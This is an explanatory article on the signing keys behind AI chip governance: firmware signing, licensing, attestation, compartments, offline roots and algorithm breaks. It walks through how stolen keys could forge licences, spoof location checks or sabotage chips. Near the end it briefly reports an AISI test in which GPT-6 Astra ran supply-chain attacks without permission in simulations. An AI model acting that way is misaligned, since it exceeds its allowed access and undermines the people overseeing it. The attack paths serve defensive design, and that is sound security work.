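# Key hierarchies that limit the damage from a compromised AI chip governance key

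## What AI chip governance keys do and what a thief gains from them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the large matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. Data centres hold thousands of them. Governments see these chips as a practical point of control because they are physical objects, only a few companies design the best ones, and training an advanced model takes many of them. The United States restricts their export to China and several other countries. But export rules bind only people and companies, and a smuggled chip works as well as any other. Some researchers and legislators therefore want the chip itself to enforce part of the rules, or at least to provide evidence of its location.

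This kind of enforcement works only if the chip can tell whether a message came from the proper authority. Digital signatures make that possible, and each one is made with a secret number called a private key. A governance key is a private key whose signatures an AI chip, or a party checking that chip, accepts as authority under a rule on the chip's use. These signatures approve the chip's low-level software, license the chip to do a set amount of work, and confirm its identity or location. In each case the check shows that the key was used but not who used it, so a thief who copies the key has the owner's full authority.

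### Keys, signatures and certificates

In a signature scheme, the signer has two linked numbers, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that they give to everyone else. To sign a message, the signer's computer reduces it to a hash, a short fingerprint that is entirely different if even one character of the message changes. The computer then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient runs a matching calculation on the message, the signature and the public key, which succeeds only if the private key produced that signature for exactly that message. Nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public key on an ordinary computer.

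A chip can therefore verify and carry out signed commands using only the maker's public key, and an attacker who opens the chip and reads out that key still cannot forge a signature. To do that, the attacker must steal the private key, which is kept elsewhere, on a signing server at the chipmaker or in a regulator's office. Any signatures the thief then makes are indistinguishable from the owner's.

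A public key doesn't identify the person, company or chip it belongs to. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named holder and may be used for stated purposes. A party that already has the authority's public key can then verify keys it hasn't seen before. Certificates can also form a chain, in which a root key certifies the intermediate keys used for daily signing.

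Organisations usually keep valuable private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with the key without releasing it. An HSM makes the key hard to copy but does much less to prevent misuse. An intruder who controls the computer that sends it requests can collect signatures for as long as the access lasts, and anything signed in that time may stay valid long afterwards. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, points out that instead of breaking in, an attacker could persuade an employee of the chipmaker to plant a backdoor or produce modified firmware.

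### Where a chip keeps the public key

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its hardware. If an owner could replace it freely, they could remove any rule written into it. Secure boot prevents this. When the chip powers on, a small program in it checks the maker's signature on the firmware and lets the firmware run only if the signature is valid. In many designs, each piece of firmware then checks the next, up to the full system.

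The first check needs a public key that nobody can replace, which designers can store in mask ROM or fuses. The factory fixes the contents of mask ROM in the chip's physical layout, so a key there lasts as long as the chip. Fuses are tiny links that the factory burns once. Because fuse space is scarce, they often hold only a hash of the public key, which the chip compares with the hash of the full key it receives with the firmware. Firmware can also carry more public keys for later checks. An ordinary update can replace those keys after a theft, but anyone who can sign firmware can also choose them.

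Secure boot also needs rollback protection. Firmware signatures do not normally expire, so an owner could reinstall an old signed version that predates the rule or has a known flaw. Rollback protection prevents this with a ratchet, a counter that only increases and records the lowest version the chip may run. It helps only on chips whose owners have advanced the counter. Petrie notes that a flawed release remains exploitable indefinitely on chips last updated before that release.

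These features already ship in NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator common in AI data centres. According to the H100 product brief, which Petrie quotes, a separate security controller authenticates the graphics processor's firmware before letting the processor start. The brief also lists rollback protection and key revocation, the ability to make a chip stop accepting a key.

### A licence check, step by step

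A licence here is a signed message that lets a chip do a set amount of work. It is different from an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship the chip and which the chip does not check. The general idea, called Offline Licensing, came from Aarne and colleagues and from Kulp and colleagues, and Petrie turned it into a design simple enough to deliver in a firmware update. The regulator sends the owner a small file for each chip. The chips need no permanent connection, and an owner whose chips have no internet connection could email their device IDs and receive licences in return.

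After secure boot the chip looks in its memory for a licence and puts it through four checks:

1. The device ID in the licence must match the chip's own. Otherwise one licence could serve thousands of chips.
2. The licence ID must be larger than the largest ID the chip has used before, which stops the owner from loading the same licence twice.
3. The allowance, the amount of work the licence grants, must be reasonable. A negative number, for instance, fails.
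4. The signature must fit the contents of the licence and the regulator's public key.

If the licence passes, the chip records the licence's ID in memory that should be hard for outsiders to alter and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it returns an error message and does no computing until a valid one arrives.

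Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. The example licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which last a little under eight days on a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Switching the chip off forfeits any remaining cycles, because storing the balance safely would require protected, rewritable memory that the minimal design does not assume.

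A smuggler with the regulator's private key can pass all four of these checks. The smuggler can read the device ID, because the design lets owners do so in order to apply for licences. The licence ID can be any higher number, and the allowance can be any plausible figure. The signature is the only check the smuggler could not pass without the key, and with it the smuggler can sign licences for any number of chips. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, or some fraction of them such as two thirds.

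The regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, and the chipmaker's signature on the firmware protects it from alteration. The regulator's authority over the chip therefore depends on the chipmaker's firmware-signing key, even though the two organisations hold separate keys. A thief who has the firmware-signing key does not need to forge licences, because the thief can sign new firmware that either removes the licence check or replaces the regulator's public key with the thief's own.

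### Identity and location

Licensing depends on the regulator knowing which chips exist and who has them. Attestation helps to establish this. The chip signs a report of its identity and software state, and an outside verifier checks the report. The chip signs with a device key, a secret that stays inside that one chip. In the version Petrie describes, the chipmaker keeps a record of every chip's public key. Other designs give each chip a certificate at the factory, signed by a device-identity certificate authority, so that a verifier can check the chip's reports without access to the chipmaker's records.

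A verifier normally first sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip must include in its signed reply, so that the owner cannot reuse an old reply. The verifier also compares the reported hash of the chip's firmware with a list of reference measurements, which are the hashes of versions that the maker or regulator approves. Because that list determines which chips count as honest, it must also be signed, which requires another key.

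Location checks can use the same exchange. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the nonce and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the reply came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. The true distance is usually much shorter because real networks are slower than light. The timing shows only that something within range answered, and the device key ties that answer to a particular chip. A thief who extracts the key can therefore leave a cheap computer beside the landmark to answer for a chip on another continent.

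### What each stolen key allows

The table covers a design that combines signed firmware, licences and attestation. In this design, every chip accepts the same firmware-signing key and the same licence-signing key.

| Key | Usual holder | Forbidden use it unlocks | Harm it can do to lawful chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Chipmaker | Firmware with no licence check, or with the thief's public key in place of the regulator's | Firmware that halts chips, corrupts their results or copies their data |
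| Licence-signing key | Regulator or other authorizer | Licences for any chip, in any amount the chip accepts | A licence that makes a chip reject later, genuine ones |
| Key of the device-identity certificate authority | Chipmaker | Certificates for invented chips, or for impostors that answer in place of smuggled ones | False entries that cast doubt on genuine chips |
| Device key | One chip | Replies to identity and location checks in that chip's name | False reports that put the chip's owner under suspicion |
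| Key for reference measurements | Chipmaker or verifier | Approval of altered firmware, which then passes attestation | Removal of genuine firmware from the approved list, so that honest chips fail |

The keys in the table differ enormously in what a thief gains from them. A stolen device key lets the thief impersonate one chip, whereas a stolen firmware-signing key gives control of every chip that accepts it, including the parts of the chip that carry out the licence check. The certificate authority's key falls somewhere in between, and the damage depends largely on what the verifier checks. A verifier that relies on certificates alone will accept an impostor with a new certificate for an existing chip, but one that also checks the maker's record of public keys will find that the impostor's key doesn't match.

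The last two columns of the table list different kinds of harm, which would attract different kinds of thief. Someone who wants forbidden use already has the chips, or sells to people who do. The owner willingly installs the forged licence or altered firmware, and everyone with access to the machine wants it to work. A regulator may notice nothing, because owners who run chips on forged licences stop requesting real ones, and owners of smuggled chips never requested any.

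To sabotage someone else's machines, an attacker who has the key must also get a signed message onto them, either by compromising the channel that delivers updates or licences or by tricking the administrators into installing it. Where updates come automatically from the chipmaker's servers, an intruder in those servers may find the signing system and the delivery channel close together. Petrie suggests that chipmakers could distribute licences from their existing servers to spare the regulator the work. Licences would then travel through the same channel as updates.

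A thief with the licence-signing key can disable lawful owners' chips, even though a licence only ever adds permission. The second check in Petrie's design makes a chip accept only licence IDs larger than the largest it has used. If a saboteur loads a forged licence with the highest possible ID, the regulator cannot issue a larger one, so the chip rejects every genuine licence and halts when the forged allowance runs out. If the chip records used IDs in fuses, as one variant of the design does, no software can reverse the damage. Limiting how far the ID may jump at one time would weaken the attack.

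Forbidden use is the harm that licensing exists to prevent, and stealing a key is an unusually efficient way to cause it. Petrie puts the greatest weight on attacks that work cheaply across thousands of chips. Tampering with a chip's wiring or meter may need expensive equipment and delicate work on each unit, while a copied key can be used on every chip that accepts it for the same cost as on one.

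The danger to lawful owners, by contrast, comes partly from the governance scheme itself. A chip that halts without a licence can fail if the licensing key is stolen or lost, or if the regulator temporarily cannot issue licences. None of these events would affect a chip that needs no licence. A chip that only reports its location carries far less of this risk, although anyone who holds the firmware-signing key can still disable it.

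### What exists in December 2026

The most powerful key in the table, the one that signs firmware, is in everyday use. Petrie's licence check is a proposal. The two schemes at the centre of the policy debate in late 2026 both concern chip location, and neither requires a regulator's licence before a chip can compute.

The first is a company programme. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its processors, known as neoclouds, to use a tool named Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It relies on server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA introduced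 the tool in 2025 and says it covers over 100,000 data-centre processors, a small part of the millions of accelerators installed worldwide. NVIDIA's description of the tool does not identify the keys it uses, so outsiders cannot readily judge what a thief would gain from one.

The second scheme is the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025 and a House committee approved by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Representative Bill Huizenga offered the most detailed recent version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would have a year to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether somebody has diverted them to a forbidden destination.

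The term covers on-site audits and inventories, periodic statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks that time signals to a landmark. The company statements are called attestations, but they are assurances from people and are unrelated to a chip's signed report. Only the location checks would rely on keys inside the chip, whereas an inventory, for example, requires someone to count the chips in the data centre.

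Huizenga's text also does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It does not cover chips inside the United States. Someone who stole a key from a programme within these limits would gain ways to hide smuggled chips, but few new ways to switch off lawful ones.

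The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls NVIDIA's own staff reacting in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review. The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The requirement the company announced on 30 November 2026 does suggest that some form of location checking is practical at the scale of 100,000 chips.

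By early December, the Chip Security Act was close to being added to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it along with two other chip measures, and Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). House Republicans then published the bill in a text dated 8 December. The Russian state news agency РИА Новости reported in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) that the bill would cap chip shipments to China and make the Commerce Department refuse export licences for the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern. That report does not mention location tracking, and it is unclear from the report whether the published text includes the act, or in what form.

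## How to measure the damage one stolen key can do

The blast radius of a governance key is the harm a thief can do with it. It depends on how many chips accept the key, what the key permits on them, and how long they keep accepting it. A designer can reduce any one of these without changing the other two.

Dividing the chips into compartments, each of which accepts a different key, reduces the number of chips that one stolen key puts at risk. A licence forged with one compartment's key fails on chips in the others, because they check signatures against a different public key. Giving each key a single purpose limits what a thief can do with it. A chip that checks firmware with one public key and licences with another will refuse firmware signed with the licence-signing key. An expiry date, or a way to make chips reject a key, shortens the time a thief can use it.

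Time is the hardest of these to estimate. It includes the delay before anyone notices the theft, the weeks needed to distribute a replacement key, and the period for which anything the thief has already signed remains valid. Lawful owners will probably install the replacement, but a smuggler who benefits from the stolen key will refuse it, and the stolen key may keep working on the smuggler's chips until the hardware wears out.

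The licence format also affects how much damage an intruder can do by controlling a signing server for a weekend without being able to copy the key. Under Petrie's 2024 design, the intruder could collect years of licences in advance, since each needs only a device ID and a higher licence ID than the last. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes circuits that generate a random nonce for each request and accept only a licence made for that nonce, so the intruder couldn't stockpile licences for future requests.

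For any one power that a key grants, multiplying chips by days gives a rough measure of exposure. If 4 million chips accept a stolen licence-signing key for a year, the exposure is 1.46 billion chip-days. Splitting the chips into 40 compartments cuts that to 36.5 million, while shortening the period to 30 days instead cuts it to 120 million. Doing both cuts it to 3 million. These figures are upper limits for forbidden use, which also requires a willing chip owner. A key that works only on 100,000 chips in well-audited data centres is of little use to a smuggler but might be very useful to a saboteur.

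### What splitting the chips changes

Suppose N chips are divided into G equal compartments, each with its own key, and each key has an independent probability p of being stolen in a year. Each theft exposes N/G chips, and there are pG thefts a year on average. The average exposure is therefore pG × N/G = pN chips a year, regardless of the number of compartments. The chance that no key is stolen in a year is (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>.

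The table uses 4 million chips and a theft probability of 1%. The 1% is illustrative because there is no record of thefts from which to estimate the real probability.

| Compartments | Chips exposed by one theft | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Average chips exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000,000 | 1% | 40,000 |
| 10 | 400,000 | 9.6% | 40,000 |
| 40 | 100,000 | 33% | 40,000 |
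| 400 | 10,000 | 98% | 40,000 |

Splitting the key replaces a rare, large loss with smaller, more frequent ones. The authorizer would expect a theft about once a century with one key, but every two and a half years with 40 keys, each theft exposing 100,000 chips. If harm were strictly proportional to the number of chips, and nobody reacted to a theft, splitting would not reduce the average harm, and the authorizer would have 40 keys to protect instead of one.

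The calculation also assumes that p stays the same as the number of keys grows. But p could fall, because a key to 100,000 chips is less valuable to an attacker than a key to 4 million. It could also rise if the authorizer spreads the same staff and budget over 40 keys and guards each one less well.

### When splitting still pays

Splitting the chips into compartments reduces expected harm if harm grows faster than the number of chips a thief can use. This is plausible for AI training, where one group with 100,000 chips may be able to build a model that ten groups with 10,000 each cannot. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of chips. A theft from one of 40 equal compartments then does 1/1,600 of the harm of a theft that exposes all the chips. Thefts are 40 times as frequent, so expected harm falls to a fortieth.

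Harm may also jump at some threshold. Petrie's main security goal in the 2025 paper is to prevent unauthorized use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, and the main adversary is a secret project with about $1 billion. Whether splitting helps to meet such a goal depends on how many chips are in the wrong hands. Suppose smugglers hold 5% of the chips in every compartment, and one buyer acquires every stolen key:

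- With one key for all 4 million chips, a single theft unlocks 200,000 smuggled chips. The chance is 1% a year.
- With 40 compartments, each key unlocks 5,000 smuggled chips, so the buyer needs two keys to reach 10,000. The chance of two or more thefts in a year is about 6%, which is worse than with no split at all.
- With 400 compartments, each key unlocks 500 smuggled chips and the buyer needs 20 keys. The chance is less than one in 100 million.

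Finer splitting helps here because it brings each year's total closer to the average of 2,000 smuggled chips, well below the threshold of 10,000. But if smugglers held half of all the chips, the average would be 20,000, and very fine splitting would make the buyer almost certain to pass the threshold. If stolen keys keep working, the average total in the 5% case reaches 10,000 after five years.

Splitting the key also helps because the first theft can serve as a warning. If 4 million chips are divided evenly among 40 keys and an intruder takes one key a week, exposing every chip takes 40 weeks. If the authorizer notices and shuts the intruder out after three weeks, only 300,000 chips are exposed. With a single key, the first theft exposes all 4 million.

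But someone has to notice the compromise. An authorizer could detect an intruder who misuses its signing devices (HSMs) by comparing their logs with the licences it meant to issue. The logs would not record licences signed elsewhere with a copied key. Evidence of those would have to come from the chips, for example if an inspector found a working chip for which the regulator never issued a licence.

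### Failures that expose every key at once

Forty keys kept in the same safe can all be stolen at once, so their risks are not independent. Let p be the chance that a given key is stolen in a year, and b the share of that risk that comes from events exposing every key together. The chance of losing all the chips in a year is then at least bp, however many keys the chips are divided among. If p is 1% and b is 10%, this minimum is 0.1%. Going from one key to 40 cuts the chance of a total loss from 1% to about 0.1%, and going from 40 to 4,000 barely reduces it further. Reliability engineers use the same kind of calculation for backup generators that can fail together.

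To reduce b, the authorizer has to separate the people and equipment behind the keys. If one HSM holds all 40 keys, an intruder who controls the computer that sends it requests can use them all. Separate HSMs of the same model are better, but a flaw in that model's random-number generator could still make all the keys guessable. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, because destroying every copy of a licence-signing key would permanently disable the chips that depend on it, but a backup that contains all the keys gives a thief a single target.

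Administrators are another common cause. If one person can approve requests for every compartment, bribing, threatening or tricking that person once can have the same result as 40 thefts. Requiring several people to approve each signature helps only if they are independent. If the same IT department manages the laptops of three approvers, one intruder in that department may be able to compromise all three.

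In firmware signing, the weak point may be the build system, the computers that turn source code into the finished file. An intruder there can add a backdoor before the chipmaker signs the file. The chipmaker then signs the altered file with each compartment's key in turn, without any key leaving its HSM. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, according to AISI's summary. Although the finding comes from a test, it suggests that chipmakers who let AI agents work on their build systems should count the agents among the insiders.

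One key can also undermine many others. A regulator might use 40 licence-signing keys, but if all 4 million chips accept the same firmware-signing key, a thief with that key can remove the licence check on every chip.

Redundancy inside the chip does not by itself limit the damage from a stolen key. Petrie's 2025 design places thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip, and each one stops part of the chip from working unless it receives a valid licence. An attacker who physically tampers with the chip would have to defeat most of them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, contrasts this with a single guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to protect physically but is a single point of failure. The two designs are equally weak against key theft if everything in the chip trusts the same key, because the thief can forge the one signature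 a guarantee processor needs or sign a licence for every security block. Petrie therefore suggests different keys for different batches of chips.

### When the algorithm fails

A mathematical break is the most complete common cause of key compromise. If computing private keys from public ones became practical for one algorithm, an attacker could obtain every private key for that algorithm without entering a building or a network, because the public keys are in the chips and firmware files. Separate HSMs, administrators and compartments would offer little protection.

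This became a practical concern in December 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They described the weaknesses as mathematical and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. On 2 December, the NSA (the US signals-intelligence agency) and two other government offices had said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

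The best public clues point to elliptic curves, a family of algorithms that many systems use for signatures because the keys are small. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, examined which algorithms the NSA told organizations to look for in their systems. The NSA singled out elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but did not single out RSA, an older type of algorithm. Valsorda inferred that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

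Other accounts broadly agree. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken, though cryptographers often use "broken" for attacks that are still impractical. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recounts that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the flaw affects a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography and could be exploited without a quantum computer. Some of these accounts may rely on the same sources, and none includes the attack itself, so the resources it requires remain unknown.

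For AI chips, much depends on whether the algorithm can be changed after manufacture. The main version of Petrie's security block checks licences with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm, and has the public key wired permanently into the circuit. This prevents tampering, but it also means that nobody could repair a chip whose curve turned out to be weak. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Designers of security blocks still have time to change their plans, since on-chip metering, which includes these blocks, needs more research and has no working prototypes, according to Ansari.

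Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the real measure of readiness is now agility, the ability to change algorithms quickly. Agility is limited on a chip because an update that installs a new algorithm needs a signature the chip already accepts. If that signature uses an algorithm that has been broken, the attacker can sign updates too. The permanent key that checks firmware therefore needs the most durable algorithm.

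### Using more than one algorithm

The usual response to this danger is to avoid depending on one algorithm. *擅长数学的AI能破解密码算法？* (胡, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Yehuda Lindell, who leads cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, recommended combining several algorithms as a conservative long-term plan. Lindell knew of no evidence at the time that anyone had broken elliptic curves, but his advice looks better after December's disclosures.

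How the chip combines the algorithms matters more than how many it has. Suppose two algorithms each have an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year. If the chip accepts a signature from either one, an attacker has about a 4% chance of success, because only one algorithm has to fail. If the chip requires both signatures, both algorithms have to fail, and the chance drops to 0.04%. A chip that keeps accepting an old algorithm for convenience therefore gains no security from the new one. Valsorda makes the same point about internet systems, which remain vulnerable until they reject all keys that use a weak algorithm.

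A designer could instead use different algorithms in different compartments. A mathematical break in one algorithm would then expose only the chips that use it, but there would be more algorithms that could be broken.

Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of security block in each chip, so that an attacker who can forge one kind of licence unlocks only some of the blocks. Some blocks would use post-quantum signatures. Others would share a secret key with the authorizer and need no public-key cryptography. In the simplest version, each block and the authorizer hold the same 10,000 secret bits. The block requests 50 of them, chosen at random, and a valid licence must contain their correct values. An eavesdropper who sees about 100 licences over five years learns at most half of the bits and would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 in any new request.

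These last two kinds would survive a break in every signature algorithm. But they require the authorizer to keep a database of every chip's secrets, which becomes a common cause of failure because a thief who copied it could unlock those blocks on all the chips.

The algorithms also have to be different enough. RSA and elliptic curves rest on different problems, but a large quantum computer would break both. Newer algorithms avoid that danger but have had less testing. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that experts had studied for two years. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that, for the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a private key from about 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million, and that HAWK's designers withdrew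 it from NIST's selection process.

ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard that Valsorda recommends, has held up better. In November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on it and a related encryption standard, but the attack would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and three companion papers support the security of such systems (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). AI agents at Google DeepMind made it easier to forge signatures for 1,024-bit keys in RSA, an older algorithm. That key size is outdated, and keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). A chip that requires both an ML-DSA signature and one from a large RSA key would stay protected if either failed, provided that different people kept the two private keys on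 different devices.

### Theft is becoming easier

AI also changes p, the chance that someone steals a key by ordinary intrusion. AISI reported that in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's test networks lack active defenders and carry no penalty for triggering alerts, so the result does not show how likely the model would be to breach a well-guarded signing service.

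In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate in November 2025 was 8 months.

Nobody can convert these results into a yearly theft rate, but an authorizer should test its plans against a rate well above 1%. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% increases the average exposure from 40,000 chips a year to 200,000, and the chance of losing at least one of 40 keys from 33% to 87%. The share of thefts that expose every key may also grow, because an attacker who can run many cheap AI agents can try every signing server at the same time, and servers with the same software have the same flaws. Defenders can use the same AI models to find those flaws first. The added risk falls mainly on keys that sign online every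 day, because an intruder on the network cannot directly reach a key on an offline machine.

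## Root keys kept offline and intermediate keys that do the daily signing

The regulator has to use its licence-signing key constantly. The licence in Petrie's example lasts just under eight days, so keeping 4 million chips running without a break on similar licences would mean signing more than 500,000 a day. The computers that prepare those licences need access to the key at all hours, so anyone who breaks into them can use it too.

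Certificate systems reduce this danger by using a few intermediate keys for daily signing. Operators certify these keys with the root key, then return the root key to a safe, disconnected from any network. A chip still needs to store only the root's public key, because it can verify the intermediate keys from their certificates.

### How a chip checks a chain

In Petrie's design the chip checks each licence directly against the regulator's public key. With a root and one intermediate, the licence would arrive together with the intermediate's certificate, and the chip would check them as follows:

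1. It takes the root's public key from its own protected memory and ignores any copy that came with the message.
2. It uses that key to verify the root's signature on the intermediate's certificate.
3. It checks the certificate's terms: that the certificate is in date, that nobody has revoked it, and that it permits its holder to sign licences for this kind of chip. A chip with no trustworthy clock has to skip the date.
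4. It takes the intermediate's public key from the certificate and uses it to verify the signature on the licence.
5. It checks the contents of the licence, such as the device ID and the allowance.

With more intermediates, the chip repeats steps 2 and 3 for each one, using the key it has just verified to check the next certificate. If any step fails, it rejects the licence.

The IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, gives the usual rules for this in *RFC 5280* (2008). The standard requires verifiers to get the root's public key by a separate, trustworthy route. The signature on a root certificate doesn't prove whose certificate it is, because the root signs it with its own key, and anyone can create a key and do the same.

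Attestation uses the same procedure in the other direction, with the chip supplying the chain and an outside verifier checking it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how this works for NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). The verifier collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three, including the root certificate, from the driver software on the machine. It then replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false chain in which every signature matched. Finally, it verifies the signatures and queries an NVIDIA server to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

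### What an offline root gains

The draft *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025) describes a three-level key hierarchy as common. The root key stays offline in an HSM, an intermediate key can sign at any time, and the third level consists of the keys that the intermediate key certifies.

An intruder on the network may steal the intermediate key but can't reach the offline root key. To recover, the owner revokes the stolen key and uses the root key to certify a new one. Chips in lawful use can accept the new key immediately, because its certificate leads back to the root key they already hold. The stolen key may still work on smuggled chips, whose owners won't install a revocation notice.

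Using the root rarely also lets people check everything it signs. An offline root certifies whatever its operators give it, so an intruder who swaps the public key in a certificate request could obtain a genuine certificate without access to the root. Richardson counts unauthorized signing as one of three ways a certificate authority can fail, alongside theft and loss of the private key. If the root signs five certificates in ten years, several people can compare each public key with the one the intermediate's HSM displays, which nobody could do for 500,000 licences a day.

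Keeping a root key offline makes signing with it slow. Richardson estimates that an offline signature may take days, or even weeks to months if the device is locked away and several keyholders must be present. If a regulator revoked a stolen intermediate key at once but needed three weeks to certify another, lawful chips on eight-day licences would stand idle for about two weeks or more. The regulator could leave the stolen key valid until the new one was ready, but then the thief could keep signing too. It can avoid this choice by certifying a spare intermediate key in advance and storing it offline somewhere else.

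Some owners destroy the root's private key once it has certified enough intermediates for the expected life of the devices. The key can't be stolen after that, but the owner also can't use it to certify more intermediates or sign revocation lists, which tell verifiers which certificates to reject. If verifiers require a current list from the root, every identity below it fails verification when the last list expires. An owner who keeps the root can use quorum signing, which requires several people, such as any three of five, to act together before the key signs anything.

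### What each extra level costs

A verifier needs code to check each level of keys. The IETF standard's procedure for checking certificates takes nine inputs and sets up eleven variables before it examines the first certificate. A server can handle this easily, but a chip's first boot program is in mask ROM, so a bug in its certificate-reading code would last as long as the chip.

Chip designers can use a simpler check at this stage. Caliptra, an open-source security block from the CHIPS Alliance industry group, has a boot program that hashes the list of the maker's public keys supplied with the firmware and compares the result with a hash stored in fuses. It then checks other fuses to see whether the maker has revoked the key in use. The chip can therefore check several keys against a single 384-bit hash, without a certificate for each.

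Certificates also take up space. A 256-bit elliptic-curve public key needs 32 bytes, but a certificate adds names, dates, limits and a signature. Post-quantum algorithms make certificates much larger. In the middle-strength version of ML-DSA, one public key and one signature together take more than 5,000 bytes.

The storage needed for the extra certificates is manageable if devices share the upper levels. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network processor, has a chain of six certificates. The top three come in the software image, as NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* explains, and the factory writes the fourth into write-protected memory. The device generates the last two each time it starts, so only the fourth needs its own permanent storage.

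Checking another signature takes little time, though an online verifier may also have to make another revocation query. Replacing a key takes longer because the people in charge of the level above must approve the new one. An extra level is therefore worth having mainly when different people hold the keys or the keys are kept in different places. Two intermediate keys on the same server add code and storage, but an intruder in that server gets both.

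### NVIDIA's four levels

NVIDIA already uses a four-level hierarchy to identify some of its data-centre hardware. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes the one for the switch tray, the unit in a rack that connects the GPUs to one another. The tray's device key is in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. The last two columns of the table are inferences from the hierarchy's structure, not statements by NVIDIA.

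| Level | Key | What a thief could do | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common root, which an internal NVIDIA service manages | Certify false product keys, and through them false factories and devices | Every device whose verifier trusts this root |
| 2 | Product key, held at NVIDIA's headquarters | Certify false factory keys for that product | All trays of that product |
| 3 | Factory key, which certifies new devices | Certify invented trays, or impostors of real ones | Trays from that factory, and from others if the verifier does not check where each was made |
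| 4 | Device key in one tray's TPM | Sign false reports in that tray's name | One tray |

The GPUs have a similar chain. From the top, its certificates are called root, model, provisioner, device identity and attestation. If "model" corresponds to the product key and "provisioner" to the factory key, as the names suggest, the theft of a model or provisioner key would affect GPUs in the same way.

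If NVIDIA signs firmware with separate keys, a thief could not use any of these identity keys to install altered firmware.

The factory key is probably the easiest authority key to steal, because it must be available whenever the production line is certifying devices and may be used at several sites. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four certificates at this level, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17, for the switch tray in Vera Rubin racks. If each site has its own key, an intruder who breaks into one site does not get the other sites' keys.

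However, that may not protect chips from the other factories. A thief who steals factory A's key could certify a cheap computer under the name of a smuggled chip that factory B made. Every signature in the chain would be valid, so the verifier would detect the fraud only if it knew that the chip came from factory B.

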